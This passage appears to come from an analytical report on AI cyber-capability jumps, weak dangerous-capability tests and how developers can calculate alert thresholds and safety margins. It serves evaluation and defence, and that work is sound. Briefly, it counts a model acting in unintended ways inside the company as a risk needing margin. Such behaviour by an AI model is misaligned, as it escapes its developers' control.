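The share of full exploits rose about sixfold in the two months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On ExploitBench, the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99, while the average number of intermediate goals reached rose from 5.6 to 10.1 out of 16. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity and attributes its cyber skills to general improvement. Over the same period, the general index on Epoch AI's scale rose by less than four points, or roughly three months of progress at the usual pace. A developer that waited for a break in the general trend before testing for exploits would have detected this jump late.

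Cyber capabilities have continued to rise. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that both models match or exceed Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 is substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card.

### What was visible before the release

None of the calculations above could have predicted Mythos Preview, because each of them uses scores from that model or a later one. They became possible in stages:

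| Time | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Before training finished | The earlier trend, and any tests that Anthropic ran on checkpoints |
| Release in April | Anthropic's slope ratio, with wide error bars |
| June | The Cyber-ECI, with newer and harder benchmarks |
| July | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 back on the old trend, Opus 5 above it |

Extending the old trend in March would have underestimated Mythos Preview by five months of progress on Anthropic's index. The best opportunity for a warning was during training, when the early checkpoint was already about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, which was above the trend. Anthropic could have seen this, but outsiders could have seen it only if the company shared the results.

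The Cyber-ECI came two months after the release, too late to inform any decision about the release. It could have come sooner if hard, unsaturated tests had existed in April.

### How weak tests delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model mathematically what happens when such tests are missing. They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that each test corresponds to a level on it. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. A test above the AI system's true level never detects anything, and a test below it may also fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

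The quality of the tests at each level is called their sensitivity. If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the probability of having detected that a model is past a threshold is

P = 1 − e^(−k(y − y\*)),

where y is the model's true level of danger and y\* is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the model has reached 6. With a sensitivity of 2, the evaluator has an 86 percent chance of knowing that the model is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance is 39 percent. The estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average, or 0.5 units in the first case and 2 in the second.

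If the sensitivity varies, k(y − y\*) becomes the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the true level, so tests just above the threshold matter a great deal. Bova and colleagues compare tests that stay equally good up to 10, the top of the scale, with tests that become very weak above level 6. Danger rises by one unit per period, and the threshold is again 5.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay if detected (periods) | Chance of never detecting (%) |
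|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 | 41 |

The average delay alone can be misleading. It is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the tests are worse, because it leaves out the 41 percent of cases in which nobody ever detects the jump. An evaluator who studies past delays has the same problem, since the records don't include dangerous capabilities that no test detected.

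Concentrating all the tests above the threshold is also a poor solution. The evaluator would have a poor idea of how fast models were approaching it, and might cut the testing budget because nothing seemed to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against delay, because an evaluator who starts late has to build more tests in less time and knows less about where to aim them.

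Weak tests do more harm when a model's dangerous capability jumps than when it rises slowly. During a slow rise, the model spends a long time just above the threshold, so even poor tests get several chances to detect the danger. If one release takes the model from level 4 to level 8, it skips the range covered by the tests between those levels. What the evaluator learns about the new danger then depends on the tests around level 8, which many evaluation programmes don't have yet.

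These assumptions are strong, because real tests do raise false alarms and tests of different harms don't share a single scale. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivities are hard to estimate from published evaluations and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their formula is most useful for comparing testing plans, and evaluators shouldn't use it to calculate a real probability.

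They leave open how to extend the model to several related estimates of danger. For example, if two sets of tests each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and their misses are independent, the sensitivities add up to 1, and the chance of detecting the model at level 6 rises from 39 to 63 percent. If the second set misses exactly what the first set misses, the chance stays at 39 percent. Real tests fall between these two cases because they share some errors, such as weak elicitation. An extended model would help developers decide whether to spend their next dollar on a second cyber test or on the first test of something else.

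### Calculating an alert threshold

The alert threshold has to be below the danger level by at least as much as capability can grow before safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning to set its alert thresholds.

As an illustration, suppose a capability measure doubles every 4 months, the developer tests every 2 months, and safeguards take 3 months to put in place. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert threshold at one test. The developer discovers that the model has passed the threshold at the next test, two months later, and then needs three more months to put the safeguards in place. Over those five months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. The alert threshold would therefore need to be set at 1/2.4, or about 42 percent, of the danger level.

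A jump uses up part of this margin at once. If the developer wants to allow for a model that is several months ahead of the trend, it adds those months to the five. The general formula is

alert threshold = danger level × 2^(−(t + s + j)/T),

where t is the time between tests, s the time needed for safeguards, j the allowance for a jump and T the doubling time, all in months. The table uses the Cyber-ECI's estimate for Mythos Preview and the two ends of its interval as possible allowances.

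| Allowance for a jump (months) | Alert threshold (% of the danger level) | Warning if no jump occurs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 13 | 4.4 | 18 |

Allowing for a jump of 7 months lowers the alert threshold from 42 to 12.5 percent. Uncertainty about the size of that jump has an even larger effect, since the thresholds calculated from the two ends of its interval differ by a factor of almost six. A single past jump is also weak evidence of how large the next one might be.

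The drawback of the lower threshold is an earlier alarm when no jump occurs. On a steady trend, a threshold of 12.5 percent triggers closer testing a year before the model becomes dangerous instead of five months before. With tests every two months, that means three or four extra rounds of closer assessment, all of which would find the model still below the danger level. If the chance of such a jump during this period is 10 percent, the lower threshold is worth using when a late alarm is more than about 35 times as harmful as one unnecessary assessment. That condition seems easy to meet for a capability that could enable mass casualties, but it is less clear for one whose misuse would cost companies some money.

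Developers can set a higher alert threshold by shortening the other delays. With the same 7-month allowance, testing every month instead of every two raises the threshold from 12.5 to 15 percent. The threshold rises to 21 percent if the safeguards are ready before any alarm. Preparing safeguards early thus helps more than testing more often, but the effort is wasted if the capability never arrives.

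A developer that tests every model before release and will hold it back until the safeguards work needs a smaller safety margin against harm to the public. It still needs a margin for what can go wrong inside the company, because staff use the model, thieves may steal its weights, and the model may act in ways nobody intended. The margin matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights.

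The margin also has to cover measurement error. If evaluators typically get only two-thirds of the performance a skilled attacker would, the 42 percent threshold falls to 28 percent and the 12.5 percent threshold to about 8. Evaluators should base the allowance for weak elicitation on experiments, such as having a second team try to improve on the first team's scores.

The formula works only for measures that grow by doubling, such as time horizons. The percentage of tasks solved can't double once it is above 50. On an index like the ECI, where the trend is a straight line, the developer subtracts points instead. At 14 points a year, a five-month margin is about 6 points and a twelve-month margin is 14. The allowance for a jump should always be estimated from the same capability, because a model 7 months ahead of trend in cybersecurity may be exactly on trend in biology.

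Evidence of an acceleration should also change the threshold. If the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2, the threshold would fall from 42 to 18 percent with no allowance for a jump, and would be about 5 percent if it allowed for a jump as large as the one above. Trend-break tests raise many false alarms, so a developer shouldn't rewrite its safety rules every time the slope ratio goes up. A reasonable first response is to test more often until results from two or three more models show whether the faster pace has continued.
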